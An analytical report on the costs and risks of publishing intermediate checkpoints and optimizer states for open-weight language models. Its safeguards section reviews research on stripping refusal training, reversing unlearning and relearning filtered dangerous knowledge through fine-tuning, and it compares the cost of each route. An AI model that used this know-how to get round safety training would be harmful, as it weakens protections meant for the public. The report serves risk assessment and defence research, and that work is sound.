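Someone with no published weights would have to train on all 5.37 trillion tokens. The final weights alone remove 98% of that cost, so an earlier state can't improve much on them. If it halved the new training, the saving would rise from 98% to 99%. The user's own bill would still fall by half, which a small laboratory would notice, but an earlier start usually makes the bill larger:

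| Plan for a specialist version of the largest Olmicro | Tokens | Share of original run | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the final weights on new material | 100 billion | 1.9% | 420 |
| Mix new material into mid-training, then repeat the long-document stage | 200 billion | 3.8% | 850 |
| Mix it into the last tenth of pretraining, then repeat both later stages | 707 billion | 13.4% | 3,000 |
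| Start from random weights | 5.27 trillion | 100% | 22,000 |

The formula leaves out some of the cost of processing long documents. The third plan assumes that the learning rate falls over the last tenth of pretraining. *The COUNT* (2026) used that proportion in experiments with Ai2's training code, but Olmicro may use a different one.

Ettinger and colleagues argued that Olmo 3's checkpoints should be released because specialist knowledge often has to be added partway through development. On these figures, their argument depends on the resulting model being good enough to justify two to seven times the cost.

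### Raising the learning rate again

The learning rate is close to zero by the end of a training run. If training continues from the final weights at that rate, the model learns slowly, but raising the rate disturbs what it has already learned. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), which extends a 2023 workshop paper by Gupta and colleagues. They trained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile while the learning rate fell from 0.0003 to 0.00003. They then continued training on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, another English collection, or 200 billion tokens of German web text. They reset the optimizer's averages at each change of dataset because open-weight models rarely come with them.

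A model whose learning rate stayed at 0.00003 forgot the least about the Pile. Models whose learning rate rose again and then fell learned the new dataset considerably better, and a higher peak increased both learning and forgetting. Lowering the rate again mattered as much as raising it, since a model held at 0.0003 throughout ended up worse on SlimPajama than one held at 0.00003.

Some of the forgetting occurs even without new data. When Ibrahim and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.0003 and continued training on the Pile, the model's error on the Pile rose by up to 0.1, compared with 0.35 when they switched to SlimPajama. A rise of 0.1 means that the typical probability given to the correct next token falls by about a tenth. With a peak rate of 0.0006, the rises were 0.2 and 0.45. The higher learning rate seems to account for between a quarter and a half of the forgetting, and the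 models did not recover quickly even on familiar data.

The remedy is replay, which means mixing some of the old data into the new. The total number of tokens stays the same, so replay takes the place of new material. For the German runs, the final errors were:

| Training | Error on the Pile | Error on German |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile only | 2.17 | Not reported |
| The Pile, then German | 3.56 | 1.11 |
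| The Pile, then German with 1% replay | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| The Pile, then German with 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| Both mixed together from the start | 2.26 | 1.25 |

With 25% replay, the updated model had the same average error as a model trained on all the data from random weights, and the update used 200 billion tokens instead of the 500 billion needed for a new run. A model with about 10 billion parameters, updated with SlimPajama and 5% replay, had an average error of 1.89, close to the 1.87 from full retraining.

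On the MMLU knowledge test, the updated 10-billion-parameter model did worse than the averages suggest, scoring 28.8% while the fully retrained one scored 37.8%. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect the cause was too little training data, and they cite a later project in which a model's MMLU score rose during a similar update. They also ran each experiment only once. The average error results strongly support updating from final weights, but someone who needs a particular ability should test for it.

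Replay requires the old training data, or something like it. Someone continuing from final weights may therefore get more use from a developer's published data than from its checkpoints. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest having the model generate a substitute if the data are private, though they did not try this.

*Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024) gives the opposite advice on the learning rate. It continues training a model for 300 billion tokens after an initial 8 trillion, starting the learning rate at the original run's minimum and lowering it to a hundredth of that. The two recommendations are probably compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues did not lower the rate any further for their low-rate model, and their continuation on SlimPajama was as long as the original run. A continuation that adds less than 4% to the run has little time to recover from a large increase in the learning rate.

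### Branching before the learning rate falls

A checkpoint from before the fall avoids the problem, because the rate is still high and nobody has to raise it. Ibrahim and colleagues tested versions of the constant-then-decay schedule in which the rate falls part of the way from its peak before it levels off. The final fall follows this curve:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\text{const}}\left(\frac{\eta_{\min}}{\eta_{\text{const}}}\right)^{\frac{t-t_{\text{start}}}{t_{\text{end}}-t_{\text{start}}}}$$

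Here $t_{\text{start}}$ and $t_{\text{end}}$ are the steps at which the final fall begins and ends.

On a single run of 300 billion tokens, these schedules ended with about the same error as an ordinary cosine schedule. The researchers then simulated regular updates to a model by training on three successive portions of SlimPajama, each with 100 billion tokens. One model was trained with a complete cosine schedule for each portion, which required starting the second and third portions from finished weights and raising the learning rate again. The others continued from weights saved before the final drop in the learning rate.

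A nearly direct comparison between continuing from final weights and continuing from an earlier checkpoint found little difference in quality. The earlier checkpoint was more convenient because the user did not have to fix the length of each update in advance. There was almost no forgetting when training moved from one portion of the data to the next. However, the experiment used a small model, and all three portions came from the same source. An earlier checkpoint might help more with a new language or a specialist field, where forgetting is worse.

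Developers with private checkpoints use this option. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, DeepSeek built a 2024 coding model by taking a DeepSeek-V2 checkpoint from before the learning rate fell and training it on 6 trillion more tokens, with 30% replay. Outsiders who had only the finished DeepSeek-V2 could not have done the same. The choice suggests that DeepSeek's engineers expected a benefit from the earlier checkpoint, but it does not show whether or how much the checkpoint helped.

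For OLMo 2, Ai2 provides a separate script that takes a checkpoint's address and runs the final learning-rate decay. Users can't skip this step because, as Qi and colleagues' mathematics results showed, a checkpoint is a poor substitute for final weights until the decay is complete.

### Resuming with and without the optimizer state

An optimizer that starts with empty averages takes a full-sized first step for every weight. A short calculation shows how long the problem lasts. Suppose that a weight's gradients are pure noise, with an average of zero and no relation between one step and the next. After $t$ steps from empty averages, the typical size of Adam's step, as a fraction of the learning rate, is roughly

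$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1^{\,t}}{1-\beta_1^{\,t}}}$$

With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, this is 1 at the first step, 0.33 at the tenth, 0.26 at the twentieth and 0.23 in the long run. The first step is more than four times too large, but most of the excess is gone within 20 steps. Real gradients contain some signal, which makes the excess smaller.

The harm therefore depends on the learning rate during those first 20 or so steps. In most of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, the learning rate rose from zero over about 1,300 steps. It had reached only 1.5% of its peak by step 20, so the oversized updates were tiny in absolute terms.

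The direct tests fit this account. Ibrahim and colleagues continued training two copies of their 405-million-parameter model on 40 billion tokens of SlimPajama, loading the optimizer state from the first run for only one of them. The error curves differed slightly at first but ended at similar values, and the researchers attribute the remaining difference to chance. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* reports a "negligible difference" in benchmark accuracy between loading the saved state and starting a new one. Its researchers loaded the saved state but expected their recipe to work equally well without it.

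Both results come from runs that resumed at a low learning rate, where the averages should matter least. A high, constant rate with no warm-up is a harder test. Ibrahim and colleagues' constant-rate runs included this condition each time a new portion of data began, because the researchers cleared the averages there too. The error jumped sharply, then recovered immediately. A brief warm-up would probably have prevented most of the jump. Losing Muon's buffer, which also spans only about 20 steps, should cause a similarly short setback, but these experiments used AdamW and do not establish that.

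Some researchers empty the optimizer's averages on purpose. When software stores these averages in very few bits, rounding can erase each small update, so the averages stop changing. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) proposes resetting them at intervals during pretraining and describes experiments on models with up to 350 million parameters. This suggests that an empty state does no lasting harm.

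A published optimizer state also fits only the weights it came from. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rescaled parts of a small model without changing its outputs. They rescaled Adam's averages to match, then trained the edited and unedited copies for 2,500 steps. The edited copy finished with slightly higher perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.058 points. The gap was larger when both copies started with empty averages. Someone who merges, enlarges or converts a published model may therefore have to transform the averages too, and even then the run will not follow its original course.

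#### The Pythia models that should have matched

The three faulty PolyPythias models show that an unsuitable optimizer state can change how a model develops. By step 1 they had the same weights and data order as the original Pythia, so they should have developed almost exactly as it did. But Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed far less easily among these four models than between copies of one model.

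An appendix passage headed "Adam History" traces the difference to the first step. The learning rate is zero at that step, so the weights don't change, but Adam still adds the gradient to its averages. According to Tang and colleagues, the training software calculated this gradient on the random starting weights, then replaced those weights with the original's and kept the averages. The next update mixed the leftover gradient with a new one, and with $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the leftover gradient made up 47% of the total weighting in $m$.

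Their evidence is good. The first visible update in the three models had a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with the original's, though they had expected nearly 1. For one small group of weights, they could calculate the leftover gradient exactly, and the update they predicted from it matched the observed one at 0.997 in all three models. By the end of training, the three were about as far from the original as models trained on the same data in a different order.

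One wrong gradient led a run to different final weights, though not necessarily to a worse model, and much smaller disturbances can have a similar effect. Tang and colleagues retrained the original Pythia with the same seeds, data order and software version, but on eight chips instead of EleutherAI's 32. Preferences transferred between this copy and the original only about as well as between models trained with different data orders. Repeating a run exactly requires more than restoring the optimizer state.

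The learning rate at a given step can also differ between versions of the training software. Tang and colleagues made a second copy with a newer version and found that it developed differently. The old version reached the minimum learning rate around step 115,000 and stayed there, while the new one didn't reach it until step 143,000. Summed over the whole run, the learning rate was about 6% higher in the newer version.

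#### What the optimizer state is worth

Rebuilding the optimizer's averages from the original training data takes about 100 batches. At Olmo 3's batch size, that is 420 million tokens, or 0.4% of a 100-billion-token continuation. For the largest Olmicro, it would take less than two chip-hours. Someone without the original data can use a warm-up and rebuild the averages from the new data.

The published optimizer state saves very little when training a new model. It is more useful in experiments that depend on a small difference between two runs. For example, researchers inserted specialist text into OLMo-2 7B for 100 steps to see the effect of that text alone. Starting the optimizer with empty averages would have caused a jump during the steps they were measuring.

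### Whether long training makes a model harder to adapt

In 2025 Springer and colleagues reported that long training can make a model harder to fine-tune, an effect they named "catastrophic overtraining". They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, and the one from 2.3 trillion tokens ended up more than 2% better on several benchmarks than the one from 3 trillion, although the later checkpoint was better before fine-tuning. If the effect is general, an intermediate checkpoint could be a better starting point for further training than the final weights.

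A July 2026 reply, *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, gives reason to doubt this. It also fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining, using two instruction datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning switches abruptly from pretraining text to instructions. With a gradual switch, the most heavily trained checkpoints degraded less, and mixing in pretraining data throughout also helped. On one of the two datasets, the final checkpoint gave the best result. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from the fine-tuning method, which people with only the final weights can change.

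The learning rate complicates the comparison. A checkpoint from 2.3 trillion tokens was trained on less text than the final one, but its learning rate has also had less time to fall, and either difference could make it easier to adapt. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) cites a paper whose title states that pretraining without any fall in the learning rate "enhances supervised fine-tuning". Qi and colleagues' results on mathematics suggest the opposite. The best checkpoint for fine-tuning probably varies with the task and the method, so users have to try several. Ai2 makes that easy for some models. For example, its download page for *OLMo Hybrid 7B* gives instructions for fine-tuning either the final weights or many of the intermediate ones.

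Further pretraining may have a similar limit. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) finds diminishing returns from building on heavily trained models. Researchers could test this on Olmicro, whose models are heavily trained for their size, by measuring how much the same new data improves checkpoints from different points in a run.

### Averaging several checkpoints

Developers sometimes get a better model by averaging the weights of several checkpoints. *OLMo 2 32B* describes how Ai2 did this for the 13- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models. Ai2 continued training each model from the end of pretraining four times, three times on 100 billion tokens in different orders and once on 300 billion, then averaged the four results. This second stage of training used 600 billion tokens per model.

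Averaging the weights from several runs helps if each run ends at a good set of weights plus some random error. If the errors in four runs are independent, averaging cuts their variance to a quarter. Averaging also requires the runs to end near one another, which they usually do if they start from the same checkpoint.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that merging models can fail when they don't share a starting point. They used TIES to merge two models with 10 billion parameters, one trained only on the Pile and the other only on SlimPajama. The best merged model averaged 41.9% on their benchmarks, compared with 43.5% and 45.4% for the two original models and 47.7% for continued training with replay. Merging the smaller English–German model with the Pile model it had started from also brought no gain. The best merged version scored 32.44%, and the unmerged model scored 32.48%. They describe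 these tests as preliminary, and another merging method might do better.

People with only the final weights can fine-tune several copies and average them. With a checkpoint from before the learning rate fell, they can also run the last part of pretraining several times and average the resulting models, as Ai2 did. This takes several times as much compute as a single continuation.

### Who gains

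University researchers gain the most from states saved partway through training. They often want to compare many small changes to one run, and a shared checkpoint makes this affordable. Twenty variants of the largest Olmicro, each trained for 10 billion tokens from the same state, would together take 3.8% of the original run's compute. Without such a state, researchers could study only changes made after training had ended. Large companies can benefit too, although the Google engineers who reproduced Olmo 3 relied mostly on its data and logs.

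A small firm usually wants a good product in its own field, and the quality of the starting model matters more to it than a smooth restart. The strongest open models are released as weights alone, so a firm would choose a weaker model with an earlier checkpoint only if that checkpoint offered a large benefit.

A small group can build a large model from a smaller one's trained weights without any saved optimizer state. Shravan (2026), in *Reversible Foundations*, describes growing a model from 1.78 billion to about 120 billion parameters in four stages at a school in Bengaluru, using a single eight-chip machine at a time. Each larger model started from the trained weights of the smaller one. For the largest, Shravan avoided most of the optimizer's memory use by training only 2.26 billion added parameters and keeping most of the network compressed. The report gives prediction errors but no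 benchmark scores, so it shows that such training is feasible but provides little evidence of the model's quality. Shravan also cites Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE, which was built from a 1.8-billion-parameter model and came close to the performance of a 7-billion-parameter model for about a quarter of the training cost. When a network changes shape in this way, much of its old optimizer state no longer fits.

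Rival developers have checkpoints of their own, and a competitor's final weights already save them the cost of the run. A series of checkpoints could tell them more about how the competitor trained. Some rows of a model's embedding table never correspond to any token in the data, so the only thing that changes them is weight decay. Between two checkpoints, such a row shrinks by the factor

$$\prod_t (1-\eta_t\lambda) \approx \exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_t \eta_t\Big)$$

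With $\lambda = 0.1$, a thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 shrink the row by 3%, and a thousand steps at 0.00003 shrink it by 0.3%. Tang and colleagues noticed the difference between their two versions of the training software this way. A rival could use the same method to infer the shape of a secret learning-rate schedule if the developer applied weight decay to the embedding table. The final weights alone would reveal at most the total shrinkage. This is a commercial reason to withhold checkpoints and has little to do with public safety.

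Someone who wants a harmful specialist model, such as one for writing malware, is in much the same position as the small firm. They can train any published final weights on specialist text, which takes about 420 chip-hours per 100 billion tokens for a model the size of the largest Olmicro. Having the optimizer state would save them less than two chip-hours of that. An earlier checkpoint might learn the new material somewhat better, but finishing its training properly would usually take more compute. They would probably gain more by choosing a stronger model or collecting better data. For this kind of misuse, publishing earlier states seems to add little risk wherever the final base model is already public. The added risk could be larger where the developer has published only a version trained to refuse harmful requests.

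## What earlier checkpoints do to safeguards

How much larger that risk is depends on when the safeguard entered the model. A checkpoint contains the effects of everything the developer did before saving it and nothing from afterwards. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs don't matter here, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out. Four kinds of safeguard change the weights themselves:

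| Safeguard | When it enters the model | Checkpoints that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data | From the first step, if the developer filters from the start | None |
| Refusal training | Post-training | Every checkpoint from pretraining and mid-training |
| Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model | Usually after pretraining | Every earlier one, with the knowledge intact |
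| Training meant to resist tampering | Usually after pretraining, sometimes during it | Every one from before it began |

Developers often combine data filtering with safety training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developer filtered sexual content and sensitive personal details out of the pretraining data. The developer then trained two "teacher" models, one for general ability and one for safety, and combined what they had learned in the finished model. A pretraining checkpoint from this run would have the filtering but not the safety training. The ability teacher could be riskier to release than any pretraining checkpoint, because it is highly capable and apparently was never trained on the dedicated safety data. A checkpoint's risk therefore can't be judged only by how late in training it was saved.

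### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering a subject out of the training data keeps a model from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, leaving out text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter dropped the 8.4% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. When the model rated each possible answer separately, accuracy on this kind of biology was 24.4% with the strictest filter, about the same as guessing, and 36.3% without it. On ordinary multiple-choice questions the drop was smaller, from 43.0% to 35.4%. Average scores on general tests barely changed.

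They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. The filtered models were substantially resistant throughout, and withstood over ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly weakened the post-training safeguards but left the filtered models as ignorant of the subject as before.

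When a run is filtered from the start, every checkpoint lacks the removed material, so publishing early checkpoints doesn't expose it. In one of their runs, O'Brien and colleagues used a looser filter for the last 50 billion tokens, so the earlier checkpoints were trained on less borderline material than the final weights. They released most of their models with intermediate checkpoints but withheld the documents they had removed. Those documents are more sensitive than any checkpoint from a filtered run because they contain the material that was kept out of training.

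This protection has limits. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more would cost very little. They expect good training data to be harder to get, since the relatively harmless papers and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to prepare. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

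Other studies found filtering less effective. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Its filtered 1-billion-parameter model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model did. That is one three-thousandth of the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can probably get better at predicting medical prose just by picking up its style and vocabulary, while answering a specialist question usually requires knowing the fact. The 300 million figure therefore applies to one subject and one kind of test.

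OpenAI also filtered the pretraining data for its gpt-oss models and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the larger model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which has similar general capabilities but had no such reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset is much weaker than removing a subject and the two models may differ in other ways. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering worked better as models grew, but warns that very large models might learn a dangerous ability from the few passages a filter misses. It calls for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

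Some safety interventions work better if they start later in pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared starting interventions, such as rewriting harmful text in a safer form, at 0%, 20% and 60% of the run. With ordinary text generation, the most robust models often came from training on safe text alone for the first 20–60%, before the interventions began. Early checkpoints from such a run would lack the interventions, but they would not have been trained on the harmful text either. The danger arises when a developer starts filtering partway through an unfiltered run, because the early checkpoints may contain knowledge that the developer later tried to keep out.

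### Refusals and the drift back

Every pretraining checkpoint predates refusal training, so it may attempt requests that the finished model would decline. Refusals in published weights are already weak, which limits how much this matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that removing them takes very little computing power. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

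Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer an explanation. They argue that a fine-tuned model tends to drift back towards its pretrained behaviour when someone trains it further, because pretraining used so much more data. For small amounts of further training, their theory predicts roughly

$$|D_{\text{pre}}|\,\Delta_{\text{pre}} \approx |D_{\text{safe}}|\,\Delta_{\text{safe}}$$

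Here $|D|$ is the size of the pretraining or safety dataset, and $\Delta$ is how far the model moves away from what it learned from that dataset. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times as large as the safety dataset, the model moves 10,000 times as far from its safety training as from its pretraining. The derivation treats training as an idealised form of data compression, so it does not predict the exact ratio for any real model.

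Their experiments support the general direction. They fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets, saving a copy after each third of the data, and then trained the copies to imitate one another. Imitating an earlier copy was easier than imitating a later one in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by a very small margin. For Llama 2 7B on general instructions, the training error was 0.167 when the last copy imitated the first and 0.235 when the first imitated the last. They also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, followed by 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but their scores fell faster once the unsafe training began and then levelled off.

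Larger models drifted back more strongly, and so did models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining by using checkpoints that the makers of TinyLlama, a small open model, had published at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. They could not have run this test with the final weights alone, so the published checkpoints helped research on making safeguards last. The learning rate had probably also fallen between the checkpoints, so the extra data may not be the only cause of the stronger drift. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual training examples. It links the drift to examples that differ most from what the safeguarded model would have predicted, which could help people choose fine-tuning data that preserve refusals.

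If the finished weights already tend to return to pretrained behaviour, a checkpoint from before refusal training saves an attacker little effort. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss before its release in August 2025 also suggest this. In these tests, Wallace and colleagues simulated an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Further training brought the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% while preserving its general ability.

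They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, it beat OpenAI's o3, a closed model, by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On a set of outside tests, its average was about the same as o3's. In cybersecurity, the extra training improved the model only slightly, and it still scored below o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" level of risk in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level.

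These experiments started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, so they don't measure what an earlier checkpoint would add. A pretraining checkpoint would have had no refusals to remove, but it would also have lacked the post-training that made gpt-oss good at reasoning. Wallace and colleagues assumed that their adversary could do a lot of further post-training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. For that adversary, the finished model was probably the better starting point. They acknowledge that more pretraining on the filtered documents, which they didn't test, might have raised the model's abilities further, though the adversary would first have to obtain those documents.

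### Unlearning and tamper resistance

Unlearning is meant to make a model unable to use certain knowledge, not just refuse to share it, but in practice it often hides the knowledge without removing it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading unlearning methods. Casper and colleagues report that further training has consistently undone the best methods within dozens of steps. Some developers of tamper-resistant training say their safeguards withstand thousands of examples or more, but when other researchers tested them, the best lasted only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

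These claims are hard to compare because studies use different tests and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) applies a common set of nine tampering tests to 21 open-weight models to address what it calls a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation". Few developers publish such results. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release.

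A checkpoint saved just before unlearning has nearly all the finished model's abilities, plus the knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove. For example, O'Brien and colleagues deliberately published an unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model alongside a version safeguarded by "circuit breaking", which disrupts the model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. The unfiltered model is useful for research and adds little risk, because it is weaker than other open models of its size. If a developer did the same with a model that had truly dangerous knowledge, unlearning would provide no protection, however well the safeguarded version did in tests.

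A developer can get partial protection by combining methods. O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to models trained on filtered data. Checkpoints from before that step keep the benefit of filtering but lack circuit breaking, the only defence in the study that stopped models from using dangerous information in a prompt. Even the combined defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the information in its prompt.

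Building resistance into pretraining may work better. In the *DETER* experiments, Glarou and Jaggi first filtered medical text out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they also took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then needed to match an unfiltered one:

| Model size | Filtering only | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering, with suppression during pretraining |
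|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The advantage over filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. This is promising, but 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, and the safeguard eventually failed in every model. The experiments also covered only one harmless subject, with one pretraining run per setting.

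The timing of suppression affects which checkpoints a developer can safely publish. When suppression of the 521-million-parameter model started 60% of the way through pretraining, relearning took 16 times as much training as it did with filtering alone. When suppression started at the first step, relearning took 13.5 times as much, and the model's knowledge of biology suffered less damage. A late start leaves more than half of the run's checkpoints without suppression, so a developer that plans to publish them has a reason to start early and accept slightly less resistance to relearning.

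### When an earlier checkpoint adds risk

Someone who wants a model without its safeguard can undo the safeguard in the final weights or start from a checkpoint that never had it. The second route saves them

$$\text{saving} = C_{\text{undo}} - C_{\text{finish}}$$

where $C_{\text{undo}}$ is the cost of undoing the safeguard and $C_{\text{finish}}$ is the cost of making the checkpoint as useful as the finished model. If the saving is negative, the checkpoint adds no risk by this measure.

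Removing refusals from a finished model usually takes less work than finishing an earlier checkpoint that never had them. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finishing a pretraining checkpoint means teaching it to follow instructions and reason, which took Ai2 about nine days for its largest Olmo 3 model. Intermediate checkpoints may not help much either. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) found, in a test on 20 examples, that auditors who had a model's undefended and defended versions gained little from the checkpoints between them.

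If a safeguard starts late in pretraining, avoiding it by starting from an earlier checkpoint can take more training than undoing it in the final weights. If suppression in the 521-million-parameter model begins at 60% of pretraining, finishing a checkpoint from just before then takes about 4 billion tokens, while undoing the suppression in the final weights takes about 2 million. The checkpoint could be used without further training, but the model would be weaker.

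When a safeguard such as unlearning is added at the very end of training, a checkpoint saved just before it needs almost no further training, so it saves nearly the whole cost of undoing the safeguard. That cost is small at present because unlearning is easy to reverse. If researchers develop unlearning that costs millions of dollars to reverse, an earlier checkpoint will save someone that money. Checkpoints that predate a safeguard therefore become more sensitive as the safeguard improves.

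A developer may also rely on a safeguard in its safety case, the structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable. If that argument depends on dangerous knowledge being hard to restore, tests on the final weights support it only while no other weights are available. Publishing an earlier checkpoint would remove that support even if the safeguard worked perfectly.

Most existing checkpoint releases fall in the first two rows of this table:

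| Already public | Examples | What earlier checkpoints add |
|---|---|---|
| The final base model | Pythia, OLMo, Apertus, Olmicro | Little, since the base model is usually more capable and has no refusal training either |
| A model filtered from the start | The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models | Little, since no checkpoint has seen the filtered material |
| Only a version trained to refuse | gpt-oss, the largest Qwen3 models | Possibly a lot if a checkpoint has the finished model's abilities, but less if it comes from before post-training |
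| Only a version after unlearning or tamper-resistant training | A developer whose safety case relies on either | Potentially a lot, since the checkpoint bypasses the safeguard |

The third row is the hardest to judge. OpenAI's tests suggest that a skilled adversary could get a more useful unrestricted model from the published gpt-oss weights than from the unpublished base model. People without those skills could also download a version that someone had already modified. A checkpoint from late in post-training is riskier if the developer taught the model to reason before teaching it to refuse, because the checkpoint would have most of the finished model's abilities and few of its restrictions.

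Later checkpoints aren't always safer: as Goodfire found, OLMo 2 refused some harmful requests more often before its preference training than after it.

The risk also depends on what other models can do. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing a release with tools that are already available. Most models with published checkpoints lag well behind the best open-weight ones, so they give a capable adversary little reason to use them. However, both Tse and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, so a developer should consider the total risk as well as what each release adds.

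### Whether optimizer states make a difference

No published study appears to have tested whether a released optimizer state makes a safeguard easier to undo, but there are good reasons to expect little effect. An optimizer state saved before refusal training or unlearning is a poor match for the finished model. It does match the weights saved with it, but those weights have no such safeguard to undo.

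The final optimizer state does match the safeguarded weights, but it saves only about 20 steps of training. That could be a noticeable share when a safeguard fails within dozens of steps, but removing such a safeguard already takes so little compute that the saving hardly matters. For a model that withstands 10,000 steps, the saving is 0.2%.

Glarou and Jaggi provide the closest evidence, though they studied optimizer states during training, not after release. They compared keeping separate optimizer averages for ordinary pretraining and suppression with using one shared set for both. In a 224-million-parameter model trained with AdamW, error on medical text rose by 25.2 with the shared set and 8.1 with separate sets, but most of that difference disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Matching an unfiltered model took only 2.5 times as much medical text as with filtering alone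 when the set was shared, compared with 3.4 times when the sets were separate. The way a developer handles optimizer states during training can therefore affect how long a safeguard lasts, even if publishing them later makes no difference.

A full training state from a run with separate sets would include averages computed only from the text the developer had removed. These averages would probably add little, because someone with similar text could compute comparable gradients from the published weights. They still need testing before release more than any other part of the optimizer state, because they come directly from material the developer chose to withhold.

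## Recovering training data from a series of checkpoints

Developers often publish a model's weights but keep its training data private. The weights still contain traces of the data, and a series of checkpoints could contain more. The added risk of releasing the checkpoints depends on how much people can already learn about the data from the final weights.

### What the final weights leak

Researchers test for two kinds of leak, extraction and membership inference. Extraction means prompting a model until it repeats training text word for word. Membership inference means testing whether a given text was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. Membership can be sensitive even if the model never outputs the text. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with one disease, knowing that someone's record was in the data reveals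 their diagnosis.

The usual score for a membership test is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Several tests on large language models seemed to reach about 0.8, but their designers had used older articles as the training texts and newer ones as the unseen texts. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes other researchers' check of one such set of Wikipedia articles. A classifier that only counted words, and never used the model, picked out 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones.

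Public checkpoints allow a fairer test. EleutherAI shuffled Pythia's training data, so passages from before and after a given step differ only in whether the checkpoint at that step has trained on them. Wang and colleagues used the step 97,000 checkpoints of the models trained on deduplicated data, shortly before the end of the first pass through that data. None of six published membership tests did detectably better than guessing on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their scores ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, with standard errors of about 0.013.

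Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a stronger method that requires far more compute. They trained over 4,000 models on different random halves of a dataset, so that for each text they could compare models that had trained on it with models that had not. Against models trained for one pass over a standard amount of data, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was only 0.553 for the largest model (1 billion parameters). Ten passes over the same data raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797 for a 140-million-parameter model. Each attack used 128 models of the same kind as the target, which makes the method impractical against a large model.

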